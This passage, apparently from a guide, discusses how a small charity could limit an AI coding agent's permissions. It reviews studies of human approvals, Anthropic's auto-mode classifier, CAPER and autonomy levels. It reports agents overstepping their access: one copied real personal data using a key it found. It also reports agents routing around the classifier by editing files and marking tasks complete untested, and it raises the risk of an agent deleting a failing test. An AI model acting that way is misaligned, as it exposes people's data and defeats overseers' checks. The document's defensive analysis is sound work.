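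### The broadest credential within reach

PocketOS's agent was assigned to work in the staging environment, but it could do anything the token in that unrelated file allowed. A tier therefore limits an agent only if every credential the agent can reach stays within that tier. If the charity gives its agent a key that can change only the opening hours, but runs the agent on the developer's laptop, where a settings file contains the ordinary Stripe key, the agent can also issue refunds.

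An agent can act outside its tier without an attack or any ill intent. Smith repeats a story from Archit Lohokare, chief executive of AppViewX, about an agent asked to create a sample database for testing. It found a key to a remote server, logged in and copied real personal data into a database that the whole team could see. The agent had a sensible reason for each step, since real records make good test data and nobody had provided a masked copy. Lohokare doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story, and he sells software to prevent such incidents.

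Before the agent starts, the charity's developer should look for credentials in four places:

- **Settings files and saved passwords** on any computer the agent uses.
- **Old versions of the code**, because deleting a key from a file leaves it in the repository's history.
- **Browser sessions**, because an agent that can use a browser may find the developer already logged in to the payment provider.
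- **Keys that can create other keys**, because an agent could use one to give itself more access.

The developer has to remove the keys from the laptop, and also cancel and replace any key that may already have leaked or entered the repository's history.

An agent in the code tier can also reach the data indirectly. The live website needs access to the supporter database so that people can sign up. If the agent can release code, it can write a page that reads or deletes the whole table without seeing the password, because the website will run that page with its own access. Such a change could be in the file for the phone menu, so a code owner rule for the database folder might not cover it.

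The charity can reduce this risk by limiting what the website's own database account can do. The sign-up page, for example, needs to add supporters but never to delete a table. An automatic check can also hold any code change that adds a database request outside the usual folder. ZenBusiness avoids part of the problem by giving its agent no way to write code, but the charity's agent has to write code to repair a menu.

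### What do strict limits cost?

The limits take time to set up before the agent does any useful work. ZenBusiness first had to standardise Dependabot's settings, because each repository had its own and no program could sort the results reliably.

Suppose the charity's developer needs 12 hours to create the agent's accounts, remove stray keys, set up the database role and test a backup. At $60 an hour, this costs $720. If a leak of the supporter list would cost $200,000, the work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a leak by at least 0.36 percentage points. A reduction that large seems likely if the laptop now contains a key to the live database, but is less certain if the charity already keeps its live keys elsewhere.

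Strict limits also block useful work. In its first seven weeks, ZenBusiness's agent merged about 250 updates, roughly one in four, and left more than 800 for people. Teams later cleared about 245 of those. Some of the blocked updates were probably safe, but ZenBusiness can't say how many because it hasn't measured how well the agent judges updates. It accepts this because a wrong refusal only means a person reviews the update, as they would have done anyway. The charity has few automatic tests, so an equally strict agent would leave almost everything to the developer at first.

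A limit can weaken another safeguard. ZenBusiness planned to have a fixed script check whether each update was ready to merge. But the isolated workspace gave scripts no credential, so the script couldn't fetch the information it needed from GitHub, and the company had the model do the check instead. The model hasn't misbehaved so far, but a fixed script would be more dependable.

People also come under pressure to loosen limits that get in their way. Lohokare says developers tend to grant broad access at the start so an agent won't stall later, and Madden says many give agents access to live databases on small projects for convenience. @IT reports that some developers turned off every permission request in Claude Code because constant interruptions made long tasks impractical. That setting is unsafe outside an isolated workspace. Anthropic has since added automatic approval for commands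 that a separate classifier labels safe.

Someone has to review each permission request, but a read-only database role, once set up, blocks changes without anyone's attention. The charity should therefore use technical limits wherever it can and save permission requests for actions that need case-by-case judgment. It can let the agent run most commands without approval in a workspace with no live keys, since a mistake there destroys only a copy.

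People also need an easy way forward when an agent is blocked. At ZenBusiness, they can see from the label why the agent stopped, and removing the label puts the update back in the queue. If the charity's agent only reports "permission denied" on a Friday and the developer isn't back until Tuesday, somebody may give the agent the developer's password to get the job done.

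## How well do human approvals catch dangerous actions?

Permission requests protect the charity only if the people who receive them refuse the dangerous ones. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, about six in seven people did not refuse a dangerous request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 143 of 1,053 paid professional testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command. They used Claude Code, which can ask for permission before it runs a command, in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Once in each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. A classifier, in this case a second model that decides whether an action may run, blocked 937 of the same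 commands (89%).

The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many routine actions. The classifier's rate stayed the same. By the formula for when a review is worthwhile, a drop from 17% to 5% more than triples the break-even loss.

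Fatigue explains only part of the failure, though. Testers who had seen few requests still caught only about 17% of dangerous commands and approved the rest. Asking less often might bring a tired reviewer back up to that rate, but it would still be poor.

### What does a person add to the classifier?

Anthropic also compared the two directly. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction. If people stopped 143 commands and the classifier missed 6 of those, both stopped the remaining 137. That leaves 110 that neither stopped:

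| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

When either the person or the classifier can stop a command, together they catch 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone catches 937, or 89.0%, so adding the person catches 6 more.

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

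Adding a person can also make the result worse. If the charity lets staff overrule the classifier, and nobody checks the commands it allows, only the 137 commands that both rejected are sure to stay blocked. Staff might look harder at a command if they know the classifier rejected it, but Anthropic didn't test that.

### Does the result apply to real work?

The testers had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose live database is at stake would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. It's therefore hard to say whether the figure for ordinary work would be higher or lower than 13.6%.

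Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it sells Claude Code and published the study in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The announcement doesn't include the number of safe commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all the dangerous commands. The software developer Willison (2026) finds it easy to believe that the classifier does better than people who have to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

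Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own settings, so people who did riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

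Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not its code.

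Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, too close to count as a difference. Of the developers who knew of past security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more approval requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. All of these habits were self-reported.

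Developers who inspected the exact lines that had changed were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, access to personal data and changes to a live system's settings.

### Single requests and whole plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause, whereas a permission request often shows one line of code in the middle of a task.

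The two percentages don't measure how well people catch danger. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer might reject very few. People also reject plans for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the option for turning down a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. A user who only wants a different colour for the phone menu would count as rejecting the plan.

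For the charity, a refund or a migration is more like a plan than like one of dozens of commands in an afternoon, because it is rare and staff can understand what it is for. That's a reason to expect staff to be more attentive, but the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a refund to the wrong donor. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with its study, which measured quick answers to routine-looking requests, but the study doesn't show how much a careful reviewer catches.

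A smaller experiment comes closer to the decisions that the charity's staff would make. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant took 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. Each request described the action in plain language, with the amount, the recipient or the data involved. One group of 34 people had to decide on every action:

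| Action that the user hadn't asked for | Share of people who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 of travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

This group blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, or 68% excluding the phone call, which many people may have found helpful. Plain language may partly explain why this is far better than the 13.6% in the other experiment, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Yan's participants spent no real money and saw only 18 requests. More than a third of those requests went beyond what was asked, which gave participants plenty of reminders to stay alert. Even so, about a third of them let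 the assistant permanently delete a file.

For a second group, a model handled the routine actions and sent ten to people for approval, including all seven that went too far. Having fewer requests didn't make people stricter. They blocked 54%, slightly less than the first group, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions these rules referred to them. Overall, they blocked only 40% of unrequested actions. The "never" rules stopped every action they covered. If the charity already knows that its agent should never export the supporter list, a rule that asks staff each time only adds the risk that someone will approve the export.

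### How does Claude Code decide without asking?

The classifier is part of auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code carries on working without routine permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an action:

1. **Safe tools.** Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions go ahead.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent may change files in the project's own folder, because the developer can review and undo those changes through version control.
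3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, requests to websites, calls to outside services and edits elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier.

When the charity's agent repairs the phone menu, it can read the code and edit the menu file freely. The classifier has to allow the command that releases the repair before the agent can run it.

The classifier works in two steps. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and if it flags an action, the model reviews that action again with written reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to sway the decision, and instructions hidden on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach.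 After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, the full system mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, a sample so small that the true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of these cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. For an agent that takes 200 ordinary actions, that would mean 17 needless interruptions instead of about one.

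In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action, and recommended it to those who would otherwise turn the checks off.

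### An independent test with vague instructions

Consent is hardest to judge when the instruction is vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 vague requests. In their benchmark, AmPermBench, the agent must delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each environment contains items the user meant and similar-looking ones that belong to somebody else or are still in use.

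Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier never checked edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the agent's changes. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it often opened the file that listed the items and removed the entry there. The same could happen at the charity if its events are stored in a file in the project folder. The classifier would check a command to delete an event, but not an edit that removes the event from the file.

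The classifier also missed 70% of the harmful actions it examined, so the unchecked edits account for only some of the harmful actions that got through. It was better at detecting commands that affected many items than commands aimed at a single wrong item. It also blocked about a third of the safe actions it examined.

Ji and colleagues used simulated tools and one model, and they chose the tasks to be difficult. They warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%. Each miss rate belongs to a different kind of danger:

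| Test of auto mode | What counted as dangerous | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions on the wrong items after a vague request | 81% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research, for Anthropic, 2026 | Artificial attacks designed to get past the classifier | 12%, then 7% after improvements |

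The charity's miss rate would depend on how its staff write requests. "Delete the page for the 4 May concert" leaves little to misjudge. Auto mode did worst on requests like "Tidy up the old events", and a person approving the resulting command would also have to guess which events the writer meant.

### What has changed since the spring?

Anthropic now gives the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether the destination of a code change is public. It has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets to outsiders, and replaced the classifier's model with a newer one. The 81% therefore applies to an older version, and the current one would probably do better on the actions it examines. But the classifier still doesn't examine edits inside the project, except to files on a protected list.

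Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. By default, its classifier currently blocks live releases, migrations and merging any pull request that no person has approved. In the charity's code tier, the owner therefore has to explicitly allow the agent to merge small repairs after automatic checks.

The other rule is looser and lets the agent send changes straight to the main branch of the code unless the repository rejects them. In March, Anthropic listed this among the things the classifier blocked. If the charity's site automatically releases whatever reaches the main branch, the agent could publish a change without a pull request. The charity should therefore protect that branch in the repository itself and not rely on auto mode.

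### Judging a command by what it does

People and classifiers usually have to judge a command from its text, which isn't always enough. Willison gives the example of a software package that comes with instructions to download some files before running its tests. The command looks like ordinary preparation, but the download is a malicious program that sends the user's data to a stranger.

CAPER, a research system from October 2026, tries the command out first. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe the steps:

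1. The system saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace.
2. It runs the command there, with no access to the internet, and records what happens.
3. It reduces the record to a short report that lists changed files, attempts to connect to other computers, the command's output and any reading of passwords or keys.
4. A separate model compares these effects with what the user asked for.
5. If the effects fit the request, the system keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

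One test resembles the charity's migration. A user asks the agent to run a database migration with a short, standard command, but the tool behind it also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the system blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

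Of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in damage with CAPER, 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. The researchers ran auto mode with models from companies other than Anthropic, both as the agent and as the classifier, so its results with Anthropic's models might differ.

For designing approvals, it is more useful to compare CAPER's approving model with and without the report of effects. Each dangerous task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With the report, the model blocked 1% of the safe twins instead of 62%, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage instead of 17.6%. A stricter approver couldn't have achieved both improvements, because each dangerous command had the same text as its safe twin's command.

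CAPER can only rehearse actions whose effects stay inside the workspace, because restoring a snapshot doesn't recall an email or reverse a refund. A harmful program might also detect that it is running in a test and delay its harmful behavior. The charity can get similar evidence about the supporter table by manually rehearsing the migration on a masked copy and counting the rows.

### What makes an approval informative?

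CAPER's approver is a model, so the experiment doesn't prove that people would benefit as much from seeing effects. But people can't see inside a tool from its name either. An approval request should therefore state what will be different afterwards:

| Action | Request that is easy to wave through | Request that a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | "Allow the agent to create a refund?" | "Return $50 to this donor's card. The donor paid $50 at 10:02 and again at 10:03. Neither payment has an earlier refund." |
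| Migration | "Run the migration command?" | "Add one column and fill it for 3,900 of 4,200 supporters. Delete nothing. The rehearsal on the masked copy gave these counts." |
| Donation form | "Publish the changes?" | The old and new wording side by side, with the changed words marked |

An ordinary program should take these facts from the payment records or the rehearsal, not from the agent, because the agent may have picked the wrong donor.

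The number of requests is the easiest thing to control. Of the eight jobs in the charity's ordinary month, six would need a person's approval: the ticket price, the date library, the donation form, the refund, the new column and the export. Six requests a month are unlikely to tire the staff. If they also had to approve every command the agent runs while it repairs the menu, the refund request might come after 50 unimportant ones.

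People also need enough time to check. Yan's participants took about 142 seconds over 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which is long enough to read a sentence but not to open a donor's payment history. None of these studies varied how much time people had, so it is an assumption that more time would help, though a reasonable one when the check means comparing two records. The charity should let a request wait until somebody has time to check it, and treat an unanswered request as refused.

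A second reviewer helps most if they look at different evidence from the first. If two reviewers each catch half of all bad exports and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. But if both rely on the same misleading summary, they may catch no more than one would alone. One could check who asked for the export and why, while the other opens the file and checks which columns it contains. An approval without such a check adds little. In the trial at Vercel, only one rollback involved an incident, and a person had approved the change that led to it.

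When requests are rare, staff get almost no practice at refusing them. If one request in 200 is harmful and the charity handles six a month, a harmful one arrives about once every three years. The charity can use Anthropic's method and plant a fake request each month, such as a refund for a donation it has already returned, set up so that approving it does nothing. If staff refuse six of the 12 fakes in a year, their true catch rate is probably between 25% and 75%, which is a wide range but more useful than a guess. If they refuse only one or two, the charity should improve the requests or tighten its technical limits before it relies on another approval.

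## Where should the boundaries sit, and who may move them?

Because people approve many dangerous requests, it matters a lot which work needs their approval. An organisation can decide this by the file a change touches, the action the agent takes, the data involved or the environment where the work happens. These criteria usually lead to the same decision, but they conflict on one request that looks simple. The charity wants its thank-you email to end with "You have now given us $180 in total", with the right amount for each donor. The agent edits the email's template, which is stored with the website's page text, and tests it on the staging site with invented donors.

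| Boundary drawn by | Fact that decides | Where the change belongs |
|---|---|---|
| File | The template is in the folder for page text | Content tier |
| Action | The agent has to merge code, because a program fills in the amount | Code tier |
| Data | The email uses each donor's giving history | Restricted tier |
| Environment | The agent is working on a test copy | No approval needed until release |

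The data boundary gives the right result here. If the template looks up the wrong record, donors receive each other's totals, and the charity can't recall the emails.

File boundaries are the easiest to enforce, but they can be too strict or too loose. Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small PR rule* compares a fix for a slow list page with a change to the rules for alerting staff to emergencies. Both touch the product's core code, but a mistake in the alerting rules could do far more harm. Action boundaries have a similar problem, because merging a spelling correction and merging a new payment page are the same operation.

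An environment boundary lets the agent work freely where it can only damage a copy, but someone still has to decide what may leave that copy. A data boundary matches the potential harm most closely, but no single setting enforces it. For example, a database role restricts the agent's own queries but not the data that the email template gets through the website's account.

The charity should therefore define its tiers by money and personal data, and enforce them with file rules, lists of permitted operations and separate environments. If a file rule lets the agent release the new thank-you email by itself, the developer should correct the rule.

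### Three rules for doubtful cases

No definition covers every request, so the charity also needs rules for the doubtful ones:

1. Work that nobody has classified goes to the stricter tier.
2. A mixed request takes the tier of its strictest part, unless somebody splits it.
3. Changes to the tier rules belong to the restricted tier.

Suppose the charity installs a booking calendar and nobody adds its folder to the list of sensitive files. With only a list of exclusions, the agent could merge changes to the calendar without review, but rule 1 requires the developer to review them first. If 20 of the charity's 100 yearly code changes are unclassified, reviewing them costs $300 a year, and that cost falls as the developer classifies each new kind of work.

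Vercel makes the opposite choice when its model finds no evidence of risk, although a pull request goes to a person if the model fails or returns an invalid answer. Whoever wants a change released shouldn't choose its risk label. Stark says Ona's engineers can't classify their own changes as low-risk, because they would be tempted to game the system. The same rule should apply to an agent that wrote the change.

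One test of rule 2 is a request to replace a concert's photo, correct the time the doors open and cut the ticket price from $15 to $12. As a single request, it belongs in the restricted tier. If staff split it, the agent can publish the photo and the time immediately. A split is safe only if each part would be correct without the others. The sentence "Tickets are now only $12" does not meet that condition, because buyers would still pay $15 until somebody changed the price.

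Companies disagree about splitting changes by size. Intercom's AI reviewer makes engineers break up large changes. Rootly found that cutting an agent's connected work into small pieces made review harder, according to North. Size limits are also easy to get around. A 1,500-line rewrite of the donation form exceeds Ona's 1,000-line limit, but each half of it would fit. Under a data boundary, both halves stay in the restricted tier because both handle donors' details. The charity should split requests where the tier changes, not at a fixed number of lines.

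Rule 3 has to cover tests, even though they don't look like rules. The code tier depends on automatic tests, so an agent whose menu repair fails a test could get the repair through by deleting the test. Vercel counts changes to tests as low-risk, which is reasonable for new tests. But removing or loosening a test weakens the check on every later change, so the charity should let the agent add tests but have a person approve any other change to them.

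At Ona, the head of product design and engineering must approve any changes to the low-risk criteria or the reviewer's instructions. Ona also treats a change of AI model as a policy change. Model changes are easy to overlook because a vendor may switch models without the customer doing anything.

Tightening the rules should be much easier than loosening them. Any engineer at Rewind can request a human reviewer by writing a comment, and an exception that silences a type of warning expires after 90 days unless somebody justifies it again. At the charity, anyone should be able to pause the agent. Loosening a rule should require approval from both the developer and the director, and every exception should have an end date. Requiring both approvals may delay a useful change from Thursday to Tuesday, but the charity should rarely need to loosen a rule.

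### Code that the checkout also uses

Suppose the agent tidies the events page by changing a shared function to round prices to the nearest dollar, so $12.50 appears as $13. The checkout uses the same function to calculate the total. If 400 people each buy one ticket before anyone notices, the charity has overcharged them a total of $200 and owes 400 refunds. The function is in a general folder, so a path rule for the ticket shop doesn't cover it.

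A shared file should take the strictest tier of anything that uses it. A program can find these files by tracing all the code the checkout loads. But on a small site, the checkout may load most of the shared code, which would leave the code tier almost empty.

The developer could then give the checkout its own rounding function and bar the agent from changing it. This means maintaining two similar functions, but they do different jobs. A test purchase in the payment provider's sandbox is a useful second safeguard if it includes a price that isn't a whole number of dollars.

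### Library updates

Library updates are hard to assign to a permission tier because both installing them and delaying them can be dangerous. An attacker who takes over a popular package can publish a malicious version, and every project that updates immediately will install it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports more than 6,500 warnings about malicious packages on npm, a public store of JavaScript code, in the year to May 2026. In several well-known attacks, the malicious version was gone within hours.

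Dependabot waits until a new version has been public for three days before proposing it. Willison (2026) calls such waits perhaps the best current defence, but they rely on somebody else finding any attack in the meantime.

The opposite danger is choosing an old version with a known security hole. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found known vulnerabilities in 2.5% of the versions that agents chose and 1.6% of those that people chose. About 37% of the agents' vulnerable choices needed a major upgrade to fix, compared with 13% of people's. The agents may have been doing different work from the people, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of the agents' judgement.

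*YUL* (2026) describes a tool that stops agents from using anything but the latest version. In runs where an agent would otherwise have used an old version, the agent ended up using the latest in 39 of 42 cases with one model and 52 of 54 with another. But fewer people have examined the latest version than any other. A better rule for the charity is to use the newest version that is at least three days old, unless a newer one fixes a known security flaw.

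Waiting doesn't catch ordinary faults. *Update from Hell* (2026) warns that a project's existing tests may miss faults that an update introduces. It collected 203 real updates that also required developers to change their own code, so a one-line update isn't necessarily a small job. Rewind can rely on its own tests when it updates its own libraries, but strangers wrote the charity's date library. The agent can prepare the update and run a test sale, but the developer should release it.

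### Switched-off features

Developers can release unfinished code behind a feature flag, a setting that keeps the code inactive until somebody turns it on. Vercel counts switched-off features as low-risk. If the agent adds a monthly donation option and leaves it off, donors shouldn't notice anything.

This holds only if the flag covers the whole change. A new library or an edit to a shared function can affect the site while the feature is off, and a migration changes the database whether the flag is on or off. Turning the feature on also changes only one setting, so a size limit would allow it, even though it activates all the unreviewed code at once.

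The charity should let the agent merge switched-off code only if the code is separate from everything in use. Turning on a feature should be in the same tier as what the feature does. For monthly donations, the developer should review the whole feature, including parts the agent merged weeks earlier, before turning it on.

### Harmless edits that add up

Two changes that are safe on their own can together cause a leak. In March, the agent proposes saving a list of recent supporter sign-ups in a temporary folder so that a staff page loads faster. The developer approves it because the folder is private. In May, the agent makes the same folder public so that visitors can download event posters. That change contains no reference to supporters and passes the tests, but it lets anyone download their names.

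Reviewing either change more carefully might not help, because the danger comes from combining them. The charity needs checks on the whole site. After every release, an automatic test could try to download files as a stranger and search them for email addresses. Once a month, the developer could also compare the current site with the last version they reviewed in full, instead of reading the changes one by one.

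The monthly comparison would also catch gradual changes in wording. If "we hope to open a second centre" becomes "we plan to open" and later "we will open", each edit looks minor, but together they turn a hope into a promise. At an hour a month, the comparison would cost $720 a year. If that is too much, the charity can limit how many changes the agent makes between reviews.

### Where do the eight requests belong?

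By these rules, only two of the eight requests are for the agent to complete alone:

| Request | Tier | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the opening hours | Content | A mistake does little harm and is easy to correct | A visitor may still make a wasted trip |
| Change a ticket price | Restricted | A mistake affects every sale | It is one number, and staff mistype numbers too |
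| Repair the phone menu | Code | The repair needs no money or personal data | Any code on the live site might reach the database |
| Update the date library | Restricted | The ticket shop uses it to close sales | Waiting for the developer may leave a security hole open |
| Reword the donation form | Restricted | Donors rely on its promises when they pay | Most rewording is trivial, and delay can cost donations |
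| Refund a duplicate donation | Restricted | Getting money back from the wrong person is difficult | A limit would keep the loss small |
| Add a column to the supporter table | Restricted | Undoing it can lose data | The agent may write a safer migration than a hurried developer |
| Export the supporter list | Restricted, with no agent involved | Nobody can undo a leak | People leak spreadsheets too |

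The objection to the phone menu is the most serious, because any code the agent releases runs with the website's access to the database. The charity should open the code tier only after the developer has limited that access and set up the check for new database requests. Until then, the agent should only propose repairs.

The objections about human error are fair, but they support using the agent to prepare or check the work, not letting it act alone. The agent can write the migration and its tests, and the developer can run the migration. For the export, an ordinary program can warn staff about unexpected columns without showing an agent the list.

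The scheme still saves effort with six of the eight requests in the restricted tier, because the agent does most of the work on the date library, the donation form and the migration. The price, the refund and the export take a person only a few minutes each.

### How does an agent earn or lose freedom?

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose five levels of freedom for coding agents:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
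|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Apply every change |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approve the edits |
| L2 | Finish a job without approval of each step | Review work with missing or conflicting evidence |
| L3 | Run several sessions and agents that build on each other's work | Check samples |
| L4 | Merge and release changes within a policy | Set the policy and review the records |

An agent holds a level for only one class of task, and must first meet set targets. If its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade, it automatically drops to a lower level. The charity's code tier corresponds to L4, the highest level, but only for small repairs. For that level, Khan and Kumar K S would require signed records of where each change came from, independent tests of whether the work succeeded, and automatic demotion.

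They have not built the part that would enforce the levels. Their evidence comes from 45 sessions by one developer, in which about 23% of the jobs that changed code ended without a check after the last edit. The agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing, 58% of them without a check in between. Their prototype detects only whether a check ran, so even a failed test counts as proof. The charity should also record the result of each test.

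The charity can copy automatic demotion without any special software. Suppose one harmful fault sends the agent back to proposing repairs until the developer has found the cause and reviewed ten clean repairs in a row. Those reviews cost $150. An agent that fails once in 100 repairs has a 39% chance of triggering this rule in a year of 50 repairs, so the charity will sometimes demote a good agent, which is tolerable. The larger weakness is that an agent that fails once in ten repairs has a 35% chance of completing ten without a fault, so the developer also has to find the cause.

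*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. A small statistical model uses 13 features to score each proposed action, including its size, its reach and the user's past approvals and denials of similar actions. In the demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 need approval. Five approvals of edits to a minor file make the agent less likely to ask next time, while three denials on an important file make it more likely to ask.

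The researchers tested Hedwig on two routine tasks with 11 edits, using invented approval histories. Given a cautious user's history, it requested approval six times, including all four times that a judging model rated approval necessary. Claude Code, given the same preferences in an instruction file, requested approval in only two of those four cases. Given a permissive history, Hedwig still requested approval four times when the judging model rated it unnecessary. This was a single run with no real users, so it shows little more than that the mechanism can work.

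Hedwig's main weakness is that an approval shows what a user accepted, which may not be safe. In Anthropic's test, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If a tired developer approves 19 of 20 requests, Hedwig treats this as a preference for fewer requests, and the developer may then get fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Two of its features limit the damage. Past approvals don't affect hard constraints, such as a ban on editing a certain folder, and users can withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest. If the charity uses such a system, the whole restricted tier should consist of hard constraints. Within the code tier, the system should learn from faults and reverts as well as approvals.

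### Does easy work prove that an agent can do hard work?

Suppose an agent has completed 95 menu repairs and five migrations without a fault. Laplace's rule gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 102 for all 100 tasks, but 1 in 7 for the five migrations alone. The charity should use the migration figure when it decides about migrations, because the repairs didn't test whether the agent can preserve live records. Meta's RADAR similarly keeps a separate 60-day record for each set of saved instructions.

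An agent that follows instructions carefully on small repairs will probably do so on a migration too, so a good record on easy tasks has some value. Failures on easy tasks are more informative. If the agent can't correct the opening hours without damaging the page, the charity has good reason to keep it away from the database. Shukla and colleagues don't claim that their results on routine edits apply to logins or migrations.

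The safest way to build a record on hard work is to let the agent propose changes while people still decide. Rewind did this in its trial week, and required 90% agreement with human reviewers before its AI reviewer's verdicts counted. The charity could record how often the developer releases the agent's migrations unchanged. But at one migration a month, even a perfect year gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 14. For rare and dangerous work, the charity may never have enough evidence to widen the tier, and should plan to keep a person in charge permanently.

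### What do auditors accept?

Business customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses the company's controls. Criterion CC8.1 requires an organisation to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its software and data, but doesn't explicitly require a person to review each one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reproduces the criterion's wording in its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025).

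Vercel also argues that compliance requires a consistent, auditable process, not necessarily review by a colleague. But the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind the criteria, also publishes "points of focus" that explain them. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says that, under the revised points, no one should be able to approve or test their own work. AAFCPAs (2023) adds that a company can satisfy a criterion without addressing every point of focus. Together, these sources leave room for automatic approval, but they don't settle whether an AI model can approve code that another copy of the same model wrote.

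Ona and Rewind can show auditors which person merged each agent-written change. Rewind also gives auditors a list that matches each control to its evidence, and an assessment of 13 ways the system could fail. Intercom goes furthest by letting an AI system approve and release changes that Claude wrote, 497 of them in the first four weeks of its wider rollout. Intercom says that before expanding, it worked with its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that its evidence met SOC 2 and other standards.

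One auditor's agreement doesn't bind another. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes increased attention to the quality of SOC 2 reports. Compliance software can also be stricter than the criterion. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked other users of the compliance service Vanta how to stop its pull request test from flagging every automatic merge as a failure.

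A company also has to follow the controls it writes for itself. If its policy says that a colleague approves every change, it needs to rewrite the policy before an agent starts approving any. A customer who wants to know whether automatic approval works in practice needs a Type 2 report, in which an auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period such as six months or a year. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date.

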